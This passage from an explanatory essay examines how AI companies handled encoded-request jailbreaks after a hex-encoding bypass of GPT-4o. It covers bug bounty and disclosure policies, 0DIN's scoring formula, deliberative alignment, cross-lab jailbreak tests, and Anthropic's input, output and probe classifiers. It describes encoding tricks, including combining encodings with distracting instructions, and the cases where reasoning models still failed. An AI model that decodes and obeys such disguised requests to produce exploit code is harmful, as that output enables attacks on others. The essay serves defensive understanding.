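Later evidence points to a narrow fix. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) published its results alongside scores for its own models, and reported that GPT-4o was still "susceptible to light obfuscations and encodings". Both companies had relaxed some external safeguards for the tests, so this doesn't show what a ChatGPT user could have done at the time. But it suggests that ten months after the disclosure GPT-4o itself still had the weakness, and that any patch either covered particular prompts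 or worked from outside the model.

Nobody can now repeat the experiment in ChatGPT, its original setting. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but kept it available to developers through its API. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that the chat-only version was due to leave the API three days later, while other versions stayed.

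OpenAI did respond publicly to another GPT-4o jailbreak. In January 2025, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, published a note on it with a statement from an OpenAI spokesperson. The spokesperson thanked the centre for disclosing the findings and said the company was working to make its models more robust "while also maintaining the models' usefulness and task performance". The current version of the note, from July 2026, records that OpenAI has mitigated the flaw, but not how or when.

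The statement is generic and could equally have been made about the hex bypass. Still, there is a public record of a fix for the jailbreak it addressed, but not for Figueroa's. This may have more to do with how each was reported than with OpenAI's attitude, since a coordinating centre exists partly to obtain and publish such answers.

### Who takes reports of jailbreaks

OpenAI has paid for reports of security flaws since April 2023. The Verge's *OpenAI offers bug bounty for ChatGPT* reported rewards of $200 to $20,000, with nothing for jailbreaks. That exclusion probably still applied in October 2024, because the company's later policies repeat it. OpenAI's (2025) policy on assigning CVE numbers, for example, excludes jailbreaks and asks people to report them through separate safety channels.

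In March 2026 the company opened a second program, specifically for AI misuse, and jailbreaks were out of scope there too. OpenAI (2026) gives examples of excluded jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or return information a search engine would easily find. The company will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

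Those conditions indicate the company's reasoning. A programmer can fix a conventional software bug in a particular piece of code and close the report. A jailbreak is often one of countless wordings that exploit the same general weakness, so paying for each could become expensive without making the model much safer. The search-engine example also turns the low-uplift argument into a rule. If GPT-4o's Docker exploit was a near copy of a public one, it would have been a weak candidate for a reward even under the 2026 program.

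The drawback is that researchers have less reason to report such findings to the company privately, and the public is less likely to learn whether anyone fixed them. OpenAI is not unusual here. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI, and many of the policies excluded jailbreaks. The study also compared the policies with 1,130 AI incidents and 359 academic publications, and concluded that bounty rules had fallen behind both.

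OpenAI does pay for jailbreaks where it thinks they could seriously help someone cause harm. It runs a private program for universal jailbreaks in biology, which are single methods that defeat a whole set of safety challenges. In July 2026 it raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the program permanent (OpenAI, 2026). Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. This secrecy is easy to defend when the subject is biological weapons, but it keeps outsiders from knowing how often anyone wins.

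0DIN has accepted jailbreaks from the start. Figueroa's introduction to the program, which Mozilla published in August 2024, is the best available guide to the rules that October. In it, Figueroa told participants to report flaws privately and not to exploit them, and set no timetable for publication.

Under the current terms, 0DIN tries to contact the vendor after reaching an agreement with the researcher. A vendor that responds gets up to 120 days to repair a flaw in an application built around a model. A flaw in the model itself has no deadline, and nothing is published until 0DIN considers the flaw mitigated. This protects users from a published method that still works, but it is hard to tell when a weakness like this one is gone. A tester in November 2024 might have found Figueroa's exact prompt blocked and called the flaw mitigated, although OpenAI later found in its own tests that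 GPT-4o still had trouble with encodings in general.

0DIN has since become choosier. Eddings (2026), in *0DIN Expands*, announced that a jailbreak must now work in at least two categories of forbidden content, such as drug synthesis and weapons. A method that works in only one, he argues, probably exploits a small gap in a model's training that the vendor can patch, whereas one that works in several reveals a structural weakness. 0DIN scores jailbreaks with this formula, which gives breadth a large weight:

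score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors affected + 0.15 × models affected + 0.30 × range of content + 0.30 × quality of the output)

The score includes the share of vendors and models affected, so a jailbreak that works on only one model from one company can score at most a little over 6 out of 10, however well it works there.

The hex bypass, as Figueroa presented it, would probably not qualify under 0DIN's new rule. He showed two results, an exploit and a tool for attacking databases, but both were malicious code, and he obtained them with different tricks. Hex might well have worked for other topics, but he would now have to demonstrate that. On ordinary jailbreaks, 0DIN has therefore moved some way towards OpenAI's view that single successes aren't worth much.

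### Why a list of codes is not enough

Decoding text before checking it takes little compute and is worth doing, but it can't guard against encoded requests as a class, because people can make up new codes and a capable model can often follow a code it has never seen if the user explains it.

A company could instead block anything its filter can't read. That would irritate programmers, who have ordinary reasons to paste hex and base64 into chatbots, and it would repeat the blanket refusals that Zhang and colleagues found in small models.

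Guarding against encoded requests as a class therefore means checking the meaning at a point where it has to become clear, whatever encoding the user chose. The two obvious points are when the model works out what the user wants, which it must do before it can help, and when it gives its answer, which usually has to be in a form the user can use. GPT-4o, for example, wrote its exploit in ordinary Python.

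### Teaching the model to consult the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), published less than two months after Figueroa's disclosure, describes a method for the first of these places. It attributes earlier failures to two features of conventional training. Models had to answer immediately, even when a request was difficult, and they had to infer the safety rules from labelled examples without seeing the rules.

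The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in writing before it answers, to be helpful. This stage contains no safety material.
2. The developers give the model requests together with the text of the relevant safety rules. The model writes out its reasoning, referring to the rules, and then answers. A second model that has the rules filters the results.
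3. The developers delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on what is left, so that it learns both the content of the rules and the habit of applying them.
4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the second model scores new answers against the rules, and the scores steer further training.

Wang and colleagues' safety-reasoning experiments with Llama used a much smaller version of the same method.

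OpenAI's main illustration is an encoded request. A user asked how to evade the police, disguising the question with a simple letter-substitution code and adding instructions designed to make the model comply. o1 decoded the message in its written reasoning, noted that the user was trying to trick it, went through the applicable policy and refused.

GPT-4o had also decoded Figueroa's message, but it had no step between decoding and acting in which it compared the request with a rule. The main reason to think the method could work for encodings in general is that once a model has written the request out in plain language, the request is in a form familiar from its safety training, even if nobody anticipated the encoding.

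One example chosen by the developer can't show how often this happens. OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless questions, so the improvement didn't come simply from refusing more. It also reports that the training carried over well to unfamiliar kinds of safety problems. The announcement doesn't include a separate result for encoded requests.

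The 2025 tests come closer. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and put each to the models in roughly 20 disguised versions, some of them encoded. An automatic grader rated how bad each answer was, from 0 to 1, and the headline score was:

score = average of (1 − badness) over the most harmful 10% of attempts

This measure is demanding. With 20 versions of a question, the worst tenth is two answers, so a model that refused 18 times and complied fully twice would score zero on that question.

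The reasoning models (o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic) were all very robust, though each failed at least a few times. GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.1, which answer without reasoning first, did clearly worse. That supports deliberative alignment, or at least reasoning in general. But OpenAI lists base64-style encoding first among the few attacks that still defeated o3, along with some rare languages and some combined attacks. In one published example, o3 failed when testers combined an encoding with many distracting instructions.

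The Claude models sometimes failed on encoded requests too. This is some evidence against Figueroa's view that Anthropic's models were far harder to fool, but he credited filters around the models, and the companies had relaxed some outside safeguards for these tests. The testers also noticed that the Claude models sometimes resisted requests in rare languages only because they hadn't understood them. That protection disappears as models improve, as Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalization would predict.

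The comparison calls for some caution because OpenAI read the answers by hand and found enough grading errors to explain most of the apparent gap between its reasoning models and Anthropic's, though not GPT-4o's weakness. Reasoning also didn't always help, since the Claude models did better with it switched off in one jailbreak scenario.

### Checking what goes in and what comes out

Instead of relying on the model to refuse harmful requests, a developer can use separate models to check the user's request (an input classifier) and the answer (an output classifier). Either can stop the exchange. The output classifier matters more for encoded requests because it can block any exploit it detects in the answer without having to decode the hex.

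Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the best-known system of this kind. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is and isn't allowed, mainly concerning weapons of mass destruction. They then used a language model to generate many example requests and answers from the list, some translated or disguised, and trained the classifiers on them. If a new threat appears, they can amend the list and generate new examples.

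Red-teamers, people paid to attack a system to test it, spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version. None found a universal jailbreak that got answers to most of the forbidden questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But the early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The researchers built a less intrusive version and tested it with machine-written jailbreaks, which succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The new version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

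The human testing and the low refusal rate belong to two different versions, so it would be a mistake to combine them into a single result. A 4.4% success rate also doesn't keep out a persistent attacker. If every attempt were independent, 16 tries would give about an even chance of at least one success. In practice attempts aren't independent, and a company can suspend an account that keeps triggering its classifiers.

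Anthropic's second version addresses some of this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate checks with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. This helps with disguised requests, because the request and the answer may each look harmless alone. A light classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more computation. The system refused about 0.05% of real traffic and used a fortieth of the computation needed to run the full exchange classifier on everything. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and the UK and US government AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked various versions.

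The light screening uses probes, simple detectors that read the main model's internal signals. Probes may suit encoded requests especially well. A separate classifier can miss a request it cannot decode, and an ordinary output check is weaker when the user asks for the answer to be encoded too. A probe reads signals from the model that is doing the decoding, so the decoded meaning may be detectable in them. This is an inference from how probes work. Neither paper's headline figures separate encoded requests from other jailbreaks, and *The Illusion of Intent* gave reason to suspect that some probes respond to keywords.

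OpenAI evidently doesn't regard the problem as solved even for biology, where it has concentrated its jailbreak rewards, since it expects that someone might still earn one. A higher bounty could mean that universal jailbreaks have become rarer and harder to find, or that the company is more worried about the ones that remain.

Exploit code is harder to block than instructions for weapons of mass destruction. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, so a classifier can block them and refuse few legitimate requests. Many people have legitimate uses for exploits, so a classifier that blocked all exploit code would have stopped GPT-4o's Docker program however the request was written, but it would also have refused far more legitimate requests.
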